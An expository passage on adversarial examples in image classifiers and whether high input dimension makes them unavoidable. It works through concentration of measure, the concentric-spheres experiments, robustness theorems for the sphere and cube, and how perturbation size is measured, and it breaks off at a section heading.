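# Input dimension and whether adversarial examples are inevitable

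## Adversarial examples and why dimension might matter

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine-learning model's output wrong. The best-known cases are photographs that look untouched to a person but that an image classifier mislabels. The idea predates modern neural networks, and the US standards institute NIST (2025) traces early instances to theoretical work in 1988 and attacks on spam filters in 2004. In 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to construct such inputs for neural networks, and a large research field followed. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) write in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that, after more than a decade of work, networks are still nowhere near as robust as human vision.

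One proposed explanation for adversarial examples is the number of dimensions in the input. Even a small image takes thousands of numbers to describe, and in many spaces with that many dimensions, almost every point lies close to the edge of any large region. If the same is true of real images and the regions into which classifiers sort them, no training method could eliminate adversarial examples. Researchers disagree about whether it is true, partly because they measure different things and call them by the same name.

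### Classifiers as regions

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, so its input dimension, n, the count of numbers that describe it, is 3,072. Scaling each number to lie between 0 and 1 makes the image a point in an n-dimensional cube. For images of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for networks trained on the photograph collection ImageNet, n is 150,528.

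A classifier labels every point of the cube, including the overwhelming majority that would look like static to a person, so it divides the cube into one region per label. *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) treats a classifier as only this partition. An adversarial example is then a point just across a border from an ordinary image.

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) used optimisation to search for such points. For a given image and wrong label, they sought the smallest change that would make the network give that label while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. An attack that must produce one chosen wrong output is called a targeted attack. The exact problem is hard, so they minimised a weighted sum of the change's size and the network's loss on the wrong label, and searched over the weight. With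 AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, they turned correctly classified photographs into near-copies that the network labelled "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065. If that figure is the root of the mean squared pixel change, as in their other experiments, a typical pixel changed by less than two of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file.

Their experiments on MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits, show that adversarial errors have little to do with sensitivity to random noise. One network, with two hidden layers of 200 units, misread only 1.54% of test digits. Changes chosen to fool it, with a root-mean-square size of 0.065, reduced its accuracy on the training digits to zero. Random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors on that network, and noise of size 0.3 caused an error rate of 4.3%. In almost every direction, an image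 can change a lot before the network misreads it, but in a few directions a small change is enough.

### The size of a change

The change can be written as a list of n numbers, one for each coordinate of the input. Its ℓ2 size is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared numbers. Its ℓ∞ size is the largest absolute value in the list, and its ℓ0 size is the number of nonzero entries. A small ℓ0 size allows a few pixels to change completely. Shafahi and colleagues give an example in which such changes can't be seen in a patch of grass, while a change of small ℓ∞ size leaves visible marks in a smooth sky.

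The perturbation budget, ε, caps one of these sizes. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32 colour images, the most common budget is an ℓ∞ size of 8/255, or about eight brightness levels per value. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly under every change within the budget. Researchers can't try every change, so they run the strongest attacks they have and report an upper bound, which a better attack may lower. Salvatore and colleagues list a standard network with 94.78% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and a robust accuracy of 0%.

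There is one more measure, the mean squared error or MSE, which averages the squared changes over the coordinates. For a change of ℓ2 size ε it is simply

MSE = ε²/n.

The division by n changes how the MSE scales with dimension. Suppose every coordinate changes by the same amount a. The ℓ∞ size is then a and the MSE is a², whatever the dimension, but the ℓ2 size is √(n·a²) = a√n, which grows with n. The table gives the values for a = 8/255.

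| Image | n | ℓ∞ size | MSE | ℓ2 size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 × 28, grey | 784 | 0.031 | 0.00098 | 0.88 |
| 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 | 0.031 | 0.00098 | 1.74 |
| 224 × 224, colour | 150,528 | 0.031 | 0.00098 | 12.2 |

Conversely, an ℓ2 budget of 1 spread evenly over the coordinates changes each one by 0.018 in the 32-by-32 image and by 0.0026 in the 224-by-224 image. The second change is smaller than one brightness level.

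The same measurement can therefore support opposite conclusions. Suppose that fooling a network takes an ℓ2 change of 1 when the images are 64 pixels wide, and that fooling a second network, trained on 128-pixel versions of the same images, takes 1.5. By ℓ2 size the second network is harder to fool. But the dimension has quadrupled from n to 4n, so the MSE has fallen by almost half, from 1/n to 2.25/(4n), and by that measure the second network is easier to fool. The per-pixel view is defensible because the cube grows with dimension. Its opposite corners are √n apart, which is why Shafahi and colleagues think it reasonable to let an ℓ2 budget grow as √n too. *The Role of Input Dimensionality* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) also reports its image results in MSE. No measure of this kind models human eyesight, though, and a claim that robustness rises or falls with dimension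 means little until one knows which measure it uses.

### Three definitions of success

"The output becomes wrong" also doesn't specify what the output should have been. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) sorts the definitions in use into three groups. Let h be the model's labelling and c the true one, and let the attacker change x into a nearby x′.

- *Prediction change*: h(x′) ≠ h(x). The model gives the changed input a different label from the one it gave before. The truth plays no part.
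- *Error region*: h(x′) ≠ c(x′). The model is wrong about the changed input, judged by what that input now truly is.
- *Corrupted instance*: h(x′) ≠ c(x). The model fails to recover the true label of the original input.

All three definitions agree if the model classifies x correctly and the change is too small to alter the true label. Both conditions nearly always hold when an image classifier is accurate and nobody can see the change, so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues regard the definitions as almost equivalent in practice.

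In theory, the three definitions can give very different results. A perfect classifier, one that matches the truth everywhere, has no error region, so by the error-region definition it has no adversarial examples at any budget. By the other two definitions it may have many, because two inputs can be close together on either side of a true border and rightly receive different labels. A theorem said to cover even perfect classifiers therefore can't be using the error-region definition, and what it counts as a failure may not always be one.

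Even when a model is highly accurate, the definitions can give very different measures of its robustness. Diochnos and colleagues give an example in which the inputs are random strings of bits and the true label is "yes" exactly when certain bits are all 1. Suppose the true label depends on 10 bits, but the model has learned to answer "yes" only when those 10 and 90 others are all 1. The model almost always answers "no", and the true label is almost always "no" too, so the model errs on only about one input in a thousand. To change the model's prediction, an attacker must flip about 50 bits on average. Reaching the error region takes only about five flips, because once the 10 relevant bits are all 1, the true label is "yes" and the model still answers "no". The model is therefore about ten times as robust when measured by changes in its prediction as when measured by distance to the error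 region. Unlike an invisible change to a photograph, though, five flips can change the true label here. Diochnos and colleagues recommend the error-region definition as the default because it alone guarantees that the model has misclassified the altered input.

### Concentration of measure

To explain why random noise has so little effect while a chosen change has so much, Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial inputs might form a set of extremely low probability that nonetheless comes close to virtually every test image, much as the rational numbers come close to every real number. The researchers had no proof, but mathematicians had known since the 1970s that something similar can happen, through an effect called concentration of measure.

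Take the unit sphere in n dimensions, that is, all the points at distance 1 from a centre, and colour one half of it. Now colour every further point within a distance ε of that half, measured along the surface. The enlarged set is the ε-expansion of the half sphere. On an ordinary globe, where n is 3, an ε of 0.1 adds a thin band beyond the equator and takes the coloured share from 50% to 55%. In n dimensions the coloured share is at least

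1 − √(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2),

a bound that Shafahi and colleagues take from the mathematicians Milman and Schechtman. With ε still at 0.1, it comes to about 62% for n = 100 and 99.6% for n = 1,000. At n = 3,072, the dimension of a CIFAR-10 image, less than one part in seven million of the sphere remains uncoloured.

The squares of the n coordinates of a point on the unit sphere add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is about 1/√n in size. The equator consists of the points where one chosen coordinate is zero, so a typical point is only about 1/√n away from it, which is 0.1 for n = 100 and 0.03 for n = 1,000. Nearly all of the surface therefore lies in a narrow band around the equator, whichever equator is chosen.

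The bound above is for a half sphere, and no classifier has regions that neat. The isoperimetric inequality extends the bound to any set that covers half the sphere. Of all sets covering a given share of the sphere, a round cap gains the least area when expanded by a given distance. A half sphere is the round cap that covers half, so any other set covering half, however ragged or scattered, gains at least as much.

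Suppose a classifier on the sphere labels no more than half of the surface "cat". The other labels together cover at least half, so their expansion covers almost the whole sphere. Unless the cat region is minute, almost every point in it is therefore within ε of a point with another label. The argument uses only the share of the sphere labeled "cat", which is why some theorems can cover every classifier. A set much smaller than half the sphere, such as the inputs a good model gets wrong, must first be expanded to half. For any fixed share, the extra distance this takes also shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

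The general version replaces the sphere with any space that has a distance and a probability distribution. The concentration function gives, for each ε, the largest probability that a set holding at least half of the probability can leave uncovered after it is expanded by ε. If this function falls quickly as ε grows, the distribution concentrates.

One caution is that coordinates on the unit sphere shrink as n grows, while pixel values do not. If all distances are multiplied by √n, so that a typical coordinate is about 1 in every dimension, the distance from a typical point to the equator is about 1 whatever n is. The attacker's task is therefore no easier in ℓ2 size, but the change per coordinate shrinks, with an MSE that falls as 1/n. For data of this kind, the claim that high dimension puts every point near a border is about the size of the change per coordinate.

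The other, more serious caution is that "almost every point" means almost every point of a uniform sphere, and photographs are not spread uniformly. A class of real images could lie entirely inside the tiny part that the expansion misses. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, sets out the sphere argument and concludes that it probably doesn't by itself explain the adversarial examples met in practice.

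### What "inevitable" could mean

Shafahi and colleagues asked in their paper's title whether adversarial examples are inevitable. They concluded that the question is ill-posed, because the limit on robustness depends on the data, the attacker's strength and how one measures a change. The word "inevitable" can also refer to three separate questions, which can have different answers.

Whether adversarial examples exist for every possible classifier depends on the data and the distance, and concentration of measure bears directly on the question. If they always exist, then no defence that must label every input, including any not yet invented, can eliminate them within the stated budget.

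If every classifier has adversarial examples, then so do the networks that people actually train. But those networks may have them even if a robust classifier exists, because training may never find it. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes learning problems for which robust classifiers exist, enough data would in principle identify one, and ordinary learning without robustness can be efficient. Yet no algorithm in a broad class, those that learn only from statistical averages over the data, can find a robust classifier efficiently. Other proofs concern particular kinds of network. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) are recent examples about convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across a whole image. Adversarial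 examples don't depend on depth, since linear classifiers also have them, as *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) pointed out.

A proof that adversarial examples exist doesn't show how hard they are to find. Diochnos and colleagues stress that their definitions require only that a suitable x′ exist nearby, and that finding it might be computationally infeasible. Huang (2026), in *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning*, builds a theory around this distinction. One part covers where failures lie and how much of the data is close to them, and another covers whether a given attack procedure can reach them. A model could have failures all around its inputs and still be safe in practice from attackers who can't locate them. Image classifiers have not had this protection so far. Szegedy and colleagues constructed a close adversarial example for every sample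 in every network they studied.

### Access, tokens and embeddings

The effort an attack takes depends first on what the attacker can see. With white-box access, the attacker can read the model's weights and compute gradients, which show how small changes to the input would change the output. Szegedy and colleagues needed this access for their search. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and look at outputs. NIST describes white-box attacks as worst-case tests and black-box attacks as the most practical. It also describes a range of "gray-box" cases between them, such as an attacker who knows a model's design but not its weights.

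Adversarial examples often carry over from one model to another, so an attacker with only black-box access can do the compute-heavy search on a private substitute and try the result on the real target. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks of the same design on separate halves of the MNIST training set. Changes computed for one network, scaled up to a root-mean-square size of 0.1, made the other misclassify 43% of test digits, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same size.

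How hard it is to find an adversarial example also depends on the kind of input. A pixel value can change by a very small amount. Image files store only 256 levels, but the steps are fine enough for researchers to treat the scale as continuous, and NIST notes that gradient methods apply directly on a continuous domain. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, each from a fixed list that typically contains tens or hundreds of thousands of text pieces. An attacker can replace a token but can't change it by 1%, so the natural measure of a change is the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two sequences of equal length differ.

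The difference between text and images partly disappears inside the model. The model turns each token into an embedding, a vector of real numbers, and computes on those vectors. Many systems that accept images cut each picture into patches and turn the patches into vectors too. CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, has one encoder for images and one for text, and both produce vectors in the same space. These vectors can vary continuously, but an attacker who can only type text can produce only the vectors that some sequence of tokens maps to. An attacker who supplies an image can move the resulting vectors in small steps, and one with white-box access who writes embeddings directly into the model can set them to any values.

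## A test case that can be solved exactly: two concentric spheres

Concentration of measure guarantees nearby errors when the data are spread evenly over a sphere, but photographs don't meet this condition. In *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) built a classification task that does, and trained ordinary networks on it. Each input is a point in n dimensions, drawn uniformly from one of two concentric spheres, which have radii 1 and 1.3 and are equally likely to be chosen. The classifier has to label the point "inner" or "outer".

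For the spheres, simple geometry determines how probable a point is, what its true label is, and which boundaries a network should learn. Nobody can specify any of these for photographs and their altered versions. A point's distance from the center gives its true label, and any boundary that stays between the two spheres classifies all the data correctly. The boundary at radius 1.15 is equally far from both. Researchers can therefore apply the error-region definition of an adversarial example exactly, by looking for a nearby point on the same sphere that the network misclassifies.

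### The experiment in 500 dimensions

The main experiment used n = 500 and a network with two hidden layers of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Gilmer and colleagues trained the network on 50 million random points. It then made no errors on 20 million new points, 10 million from each sphere.

They then attacked the network by starting at a random point and taking small steps that raise the network's loss, rescaling the point after each step to put it back on its sphere. The true label therefore can't change, and the altered point is exactly as probable as the original. The attack found errors at a mean distance of 0.18 from the starting point. By comparison, two random points on the unit sphere are typically about 1.41 apart, and the closest pair among 10,000 random points was 1.25 apart, about seven times the mean distance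 to an error.

When the attack was free to leave the sphere, it found errors at about half the distance. It also found errors far from the true boundary, at radii as small as 0.6 and as large as 2.4, although random sampling at those radii found none. Gilmer and colleagues then took the plane through the origin that contains two of the adversarial directions. The network mislabelled every point on the circle where that plane cuts the outer sphere.

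Errors on the data itself are not this common in every synthetic task. In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) studied a visual task with a known true boundary and approximated training on unlimited data. When they restricted the attack to inputs that the task could produce, 90% of the adversarial errors disappeared, and most of the rest were near the true boundary.

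The errors depended on the dimension n. With n = 2, the same network trained on only 100 points made no visible error on either circle. The attack found no errors when n was below 100, and at n = 100 the mean distance to an error was still about 0.7.

### From error rate to distance

Gilmer and colleagues proved a theorem that explains the nearby errors without reference to the network's design. Let p be a classifier's accuracy on the inner sphere. The mean distance from a random point on that sphere to the nearest error is then at most of order

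Φ⁻¹(p)/√n,

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. For an accuracy of 99% it is 2.33.

The isoperimetric inequality implies that the best arrangement of errors for the defender is a round cap, the part of the sphere above some height, because scattered errors would be close to more points. The remaining step is to work out how far a typical point is from the cap.

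On an ordinary globe, a cap that holds 1% of the surface is a small patch around the pole. If the equator is at height 0 and the pole at height 1, the cap starts at height 0.98. On a sphere in n dimensions, when n is large, the height of a random point is approximately normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√n. The highest 1% of points are more than 2.33 standard deviations above the equator, so for n = 500 the cap starts at height 2.33/√500, or about 0.10. It still contains the pole, but nearly all of its area is close to its lower edge. A typical point is near the equator, so it is about 0.10 from an error in the cap.

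The same calculation for smaller error rates gives these mean distances:

| Share of the inner sphere in error | Φ⁻¹(p) | n = 500 | n = 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.33 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| 0.01% | 3.72 | 0.17 | 0.017 |
| 1 in 10 million | 5.20 | 0.23 | 0.023 |

(The published proof sketch has an extra factor of √2. When Gilmer and colleagues sampled a million points and measured their distances to real caps, the formula without that factor fitted.)

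Reducing the error rate from 1% to one in ten million, a factor of 100,000, only slightly more than doubles the mean distance to the nearest error. For a mean distance of 0.15, half the gap between the spheres, the error rate can be at most about 0.04% at n = 500 and about 10⁻²⁶ at n = 5,000. The second rate is too low to confirm by testing random points. Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, state the general rule that the error rate must fall exponentially with the dimension to keep errors a fixed distance away.

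The theorem only sets a maximum distance to the errors, so those of real networks could have been much closer. Gilmer and colleagues compared three designs at n = 500: a small ReLU network, a ReLU network eight layers deep with over 29 million parameters, and a simpler one described below. They trained each on amounts of data ranging from 1,000 points to an unlimited supply, and measured error rate and distance repeatedly during training. In all three, the errors were about as far away as a cap of the same size would be. The measured distances may be slightly too large, since the attack doesn't always find the closest error, but there is no sign that these networks were unusually fragile for their error rates. Because the errors were already near the maximum distance, only a lower error rate could have moved them much farther away.

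### Whether the error rate can be zero

The formula applies to any error rate above zero, however small. At exactly zero there is no cap and nothing for an attack to find. Gilmer and colleagues tested whether a network could get there with a design simple enough to analyse completely. This "quadratic network" has one hidden layer, which squares its inputs. After a suitable rotation of the axes, its decision boundary is

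α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + αₙzₙ² = 1,

an ellipsoid with one learned coefficient αᵢ for each axis. The point where axis i meets the inner sphere has zᵢ = 1 and zeros elsewhere, so the sum there is αᵢ, which mustn't exceed 1. Where the same axis meets the outer sphere the sum is 1.69αᵢ, which mustn't fall below 1. The network is therefore perfect on both spheres exactly when every coefficient is between 0.59 and 1.

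With 1,000 hidden units and unlimited fresh training points at n = 500, every coefficient fell in that range. The network had learned a perfect boundary, so it had no adversarial examples on the spheres. In high dimensions, even a small error rate puts errors close to correctly classified points, but the error rate can still be zero.

When Gilmer and colleagues trained the same network on a fixed set of a million points, it again made no errors on ten million random points from each sphere, but this time most of its coefficients were wrong and it had adversarial examples. The published figures for this run conflict, though not in a way that affects the main finding. The text of the final version gives 325 of the 500 coefficients as out of range and an estimated error rate of 10⁻²⁰, while a figure caption and an earlier version of the text give 394 and 10⁻¹¹. Both error rates are extrapolated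 from a normal approximation, and the researchers were unsure how accurate it was for events this rare.

A network with most of its coefficients wrong can still be this accurate because the individual mistakes cancel. At a random point of the inner sphere, each zᵢ² is about 1/500, so the sum is close to the average of the coefficients. Suppose the coefficients are spread evenly between 0.05 and 1.55. About 73% of them are then out of range, but their average is 0.8, and the normal approximation gives an error rate of about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ on the inner sphere. An attacker undoes the cancellation by moving the point towards the axes with the largest coefficients.

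A network can classify almost every point correctly even when half of the input directions have no effect on its output. On spheres in 2,000 dimensions, a quadratic network with 1,000 hidden units can respond to at most 1,000 directions, so it must mislabel any outer point that lies entirely in the remaining directions. Gilmer and colleagues trained such a network and estimated its error rates at 10⁻²¹ on the inner sphere and 10⁻⁹ on the outer. A network may therefore need far fewer hidden units to reach near-perfect accuracy than to make no errors.

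Ordinary training also doesn't necessarily preserve a perfect solution. In another run, the researchers started the quadratic network with every coefficient in range. During training, the average loss on test points fell, but the worst-case loss rose sharply, and within 1,000 steps the network had adversarial examples again. The training objective rewards confident answers on typical points, where a few bad coefficients do no harm.

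*Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (2019) describes a similar gap between accuracy on typical points and on chosen points, using spheres of radius 1 and 1.1. A large ReLU network trained on 65,536 points classified random test points accurately but misclassified all of its training points when they were moved straight across to the other sphere.

Other methods do better because they use the symmetry of the problem. Two random points are about 1.41 apart if both are on the inner sphere, 1.64 if they are on different spheres, and 1.84 if both are on the outer sphere. Linking every pair closer than a threshold just above 1.41 therefore joins the inner points into one large cluster and leaves the outer points isolated. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) turns this into a classifier that is nearly perfect even under attack. *Sufficient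 Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples* (2018) reaches a similar conclusion for an idealised model with rotational symmetry built in, which treats all points on a sphere alike and so has effectively seen the label of every point. Both methods require knowledge about the data that nobody has for photographs.

In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) call the original experiment "under-sampled" and point out that a classifier can be right everywhere on the spheres and still be wrong close to them. They also proved that the best boundary depends on how one measures a change. For ℓ2 changes, it is the sphere of radius 1.15, which is 0.15 from the data everywhere. The best boundary for ℓ∞ changes also makes no errors on the spheres, but it comes much closer to the inner one in places. At n = 500, their construction puts it only about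 0.03 away in ℓ2 distance where a coordinate axis meets the inner sphere, and that distance shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

An attacker without access to the weights also has to find the errors. Głuch and Urbanke studied a simplified case in which the errors form a single cap that covers 1% of a sphere and points in a random direction. They proved that an attacker who can only send queries needs a number of queries proportional to n to do nearly as well as one who knows the classifier exactly. They conjecture that the quadratic network is at least as hard to attack, and expect about n² queries to be enough, since roughly that many numbers describe its ellipsoid. This gives some protection, but for n = 500 the attacker would need at most a few hundred thousand queries.

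### The same link in image classifiers

A version of the theorem applies to photographs with random noise added. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, took an image and added independent normal noise of standard deviation σ to every coordinate. In high dimensions the noisy copies lie close to a sphere of radius σ√n around the image. If the classifier's boundary is flat, and it misclassifies a share μ of the copies, the nearest error is at a distance of

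σ · Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)

from the original. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, this is 0.23 whatever the dimension. The length of the noise does grow with dimension, from about 0.17 for n = 3 to 5.54 for n = 3,072, the size of a CIFAR-10 image. A network that withstands 99% of random changes of length 5.54 can therefore still fail under a chosen change less than a twentieth as long.

Neural networks don't have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers. For each test image, they found the noise level that caused 1% errors, then used an attack to search for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to that error was close to the prediction for a flat boundary. The prediction was least accurate for an adversarially trained network, where errors were farther away than predicted. The formula can also miss a closer error with a different label.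 One ImageNet model labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle", and from that rate the formula predicts an error at a distance of 0.246. A targeted attack found one at 0.189, but an attack that allowed any wrong label found "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024.

For the noisy copies themselves, the formula is a proven limit for every classifier. If a share μ of the copies is misclassified, at least half of all the copies must lie within σ · Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) of an error, and no boundary keeps errors farther away than a flat one. The five networks that Ford and colleagues measured were already close to this limit. Moving the errors farther from noisy images requires reducing the error rate in noise.

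Clean photographs are different because they don't spread evenly in all directions. To show this with MNIST digits, Gilmer and colleagues took the direction in which the images vary most and marked off the 1% of images farthest along it. If a classifier made all its errors there, the mean ℓ2 distance to an error would be about 6.6. So no theorem can guarantee a smaller mean distance for MNIST at a 1% error rate. A standard convolutional network they trained had an error rate of 0.7% and a mean distance of 1.3. The published estimates for an adversarially trained network were 1.4% and 5.0, though a stronger attack would probably lower the distance.

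## Theorems that hold for every classifier on continuous inputs

Photographs don't lie evenly on a sphere, so the guarantee for the concentric spheres doesn't carry over to them. In 2018, several researchers proved similar guarantees for much wider sets of distributions. Their theorems hold for every classifier but differ in their assumptions about the data.

### The proof on the sphere

Shafahi and colleagues start with the unit sphere but let each class be denser in some parts of it than in others. They summarise a class by its density bound, U, which is its highest density relative to the uniform distribution. A class that covers the whole sphere evenly has U = 1, and one that covers a thousandth of it evenly has U = 1,000.

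The proof applies to any classifier and any class, such as "cat", that covers at most half of the sphere. This excludes at most one class, because two classes can't both cover more than half. The proof has four steps.

1. The points that the classifier labels something other than "cat" cover at least half of the sphere.
2. By the isoperimetric inequality, the ε-expansion of those points covers all of the sphere except a share of at most δ = √(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2).
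3. A cat is safe only if the classifier labels it "cat" and also labels every point within ε of it "cat". Safe points therefore lie outside the expansion, and they cover at most δ of the sphere.
4. A region that covers a share δ of the sphere holds at most U·δ of the cats. The probability that a random cat is safe is therefore at most U·δ.

So with probability at least 1 − U·δ, the classifier either gets a random cat wrong or has an adversarial example within ε of it. For n = 3,072 and ε = 0.1, δ is about 1.3 × 10⁻⁷. If cats are spread evenly over a thousandth of the sphere, U is 1,000, and at most about one cat in 7,400 is classified correctly with no adversarial example within ε. If U is above 7.4 million, the bound is negative and guarantees nothing. The proof uses the data only in step 4, through U, and the earlier steps are about volume.

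The theorem uses the corrupted-instance definition, so it covers perfect classifiers too, but some of the nearby points it counts may really be dogs.

### From the sphere to the cube

Images with pixel values between 0 and 1 are points in a cube. On the cube, the shape that expands least depends on the set's volume and on ε, whereas on the sphere it is always a round cap. Shafahi and colleagues got around this by using an inequality for the normal distribution, where the sets that expand least are always half-spaces, meaning everything on one side of a flat cut.

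If we draw n independent standard normal numbers and replace each number z by Φ(z), the share of the normal distribution below z, the results are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. They therefore form a uniformly random point of the cube. The slope of Φ is at most 1/√(2π), or about 0.40, so two normal vectors a distance t apart map to points of the cube at most 0.40t apart.

For a set that holds at least half of the normal distribution, the share of points farther than t from it is at most 1 − Φ(t), which is less than exp(−t²/2)/(t√(2π)). Setting t = √(2π)·ε and repeating steps 3 and 4 gives the theorem for the cube. With an ℓ2 budget of ε, a random image of the class is misclassified or has an adversarial example with a probability of at least

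1 − U · exp(−πε²)/(2πε).

The published theorem has 2π in the exponent instead of π, which Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues identify as a typo because the proof leads to π. With 2π, the theorem is false. One counterexample is a classifier that labels images by whether their average pixel is brighter than mid-grey. In high dimensions, about 2 × 10⁻¹² of the cube's volume has the "bright" label and lies more than a distance of 2 from the boundary, while the published formula would allow at most 1 × 10⁻¹². The same classifier shows that the corrected theorem is nearly as strong as possible, because a better proof could shorten its distances by at most 28%.

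| ℓ2 budget ε | Guarantee for U = 1 | U at which the guarantee disappears |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 85.5% | 6.9 |
| 1 | 99.3% | 145 |
| 2 | 99.99997% | 3.6 million |
| 10 | all but about 1 in 10¹³⁸ | about 10¹³⁸ |

The dimension n doesn't appear in the formula. The cube's diameter, √n, is 55 for a 32-by-32 colour image and 388 for a 224-by-224 one, so an ℓ2 budget of 1 is 1.8% of the diameter for the first and 0.26% for the second. Extra dimensions help the attacker when the budget is measured as change per pixel, but not when it is measured in ℓ2 size. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues rewrite the exponent as −πn·MSE, where MSE is the mean squared error. For a fixed MSE and a fixed U, the guarantee approaches 100% as n grows.

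Holding U fixed is a strong assumption. U = 1 simplifies the arithmetic, but it means that the class covers the whole cube evenly, and if every class did so, they would be indistinguishable. Ten classes that don't overlap can't all have a U below 10, and U = 10 lowers the guarantee at ε = 1 to 93%. More seriously, U can grow exponentially with n. Shafahi and colleagues use example changes of ℓ2 size 10, for which the table allows a U of up to 10¹³⁸. But for 224-by-224 colour images, a class that fills a box evenly and misses only 0.3% of each coordinate's range has a U of about 10¹⁹⁶.

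The theorem no longer guarantees adversarial examples in that case, but they may still exist. If all the classes share the box, one can stretch it to fill the cube, which changes distances by only 0.3%, and apply the theorem again. So a large U means that this proof fails, but it isn't evidence that a robust classifier exists.

If the images of a class lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the cube, U is infinite. Shafahi and colleagues suggest adding a little uniform noise to every pixel, which gives the class a positive volume, and then looking for adversarial examples of the noisy images. This makes U finite but not necessarily small. Noise of up to 0.1 in either direction spreads a single image over a box with sides of 0.2, so U could still be as high as 5ⁿ.

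Requiring just one image in the class to have an adversarial example relaxes the size requirement only a little. Shafahi and colleagues also proved that such an image exists if the class occupies more than ½·exp(−πε²) of the cube. When the perturbation budget ε is a tenth of the cube's diameter, this threshold is roughly the volume of a box with sides of 0.97.

A classifier can also avoid the conclusions of these theorems by abstaining. If it outputs "don't know" on most of the cube, the regions with real labels can be small and far apart. An attacker could still push images into the "don't know" region, which would make the classifier less useful but wouldn't produce a wrong label.

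### Why the ℓ∞ guarantee is weak on the cube

A change of ℓ2 size ε has an ℓ∞ size of at most ε, so the guarantee for the cube also holds for ℓ∞. The guarantee is almost useless for ℓ∞, because a budget of 1 already lets the attacker replace any image with any other. At the common budget of 8/255, or 0.031, the formula gives a negative number.

Part of this weakness comes from the approximation to 1 − Φ(t) in the last step. Without it, for a class with U = 1 and a classifier that assigns it half of the cube, the guarantee at 8/255 is 53.1%. But the classifier mislabels 50% of that class before any attack, so the guaranteed gain from the attack is only about three percentage points.

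A classifier that checks only whether one pixel is brighter than mid-grey shows that no proof could do much better. An ℓ∞ attacker may change every pixel by 0.031, but only the change to that pixel matters, and it moves 3.1% of the cube across the boundary. An ℓ2 attacker can apply the whole allowed perturbation to that pixel, so the same classifier is easy to fool in ℓ2.

The ℓ∞ guarantee improves when there are many labels. With a thousand labels, at least one covers no more than a thousandth of the cube. If a class's images are spread evenly over such a region, the sharper formula guarantees adversarial examples at 8/255 for just under a quarter of them.

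Shafahi and colleagues remark that ℓ∞ guarantees are much stronger on the sphere. Much of the difference comes from scale, because a typical coordinate on the unit sphere is only about 1/√n. To fool a classifier that uses only the sign of one coordinate, an attacker must still change that coordinate by about its typical size.

### Any space that concentrates

*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2019) uses the error-region definition instead, so its theorem requires that the classifier already make some mistakes on ordinary inputs. But the theorem applies to any space with a distance and a probability distribution, as long as the distribution concentrates.

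These theorems rely only on the concentration function α. If a set holds at least half of the probability, expanding it by b leaves at most α(b) uncovered. Suppose the classifier errs on a share r of inputs, and b₁ is large enough that α(b₁) < r. Expanding the error region by b₁ must then cover at least half of the probability. Otherwise, the points outside the expansion would hold more than half, so at most α(b₁) of the probability would lie more than b₁ away from them. The entire error region lies that far away, so it would hold at most α(b₁), which contradicts α(b₁) < r. Expanding by a further b₂ leaves at most α(b₂) uncovered, so all but at most α(b₂) of the probability lies within b₁ + b₂ of the error region.

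Mahloujifar and colleagues then apply this to normal Lévy families. These are sequences of spaces, one for each dimension n, in which α(b) is at most k₁·exp(−k₂b²n) for two fixed constants. To put all but a share s of inputs within reach of an error, the attacker needs a budget of about

[√ln(k₁/r) + √ln(k₁/s)] / √(k₂n).

On the unit sphere with n = 3,072, a classifier with a 1% error rate has an error within 0.104 of 99% of all points. The round-cap argument, which uses the exact shape of the sphere, gives 0.084, so the general method costs about a quarter more distance. (The paper's abstract gives budgets of order √n because it measures distance on a scale where the diameter is about n. On either scale the budget is about 1/√n of the diameter.)

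Besides the sphere, the known normal Lévy families include the normal distribution, the solid ball and the cube, all with suitably scaled Euclidean distance. They also include the set of all orderings of n items and any distribution with independent coordinates, both with Hamming distance. In those two cases, the attacker changes about √n of the n positions. Mahloujifar and colleagues left open whether natural images form a space that concentrates.

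### Images from a smooth generator

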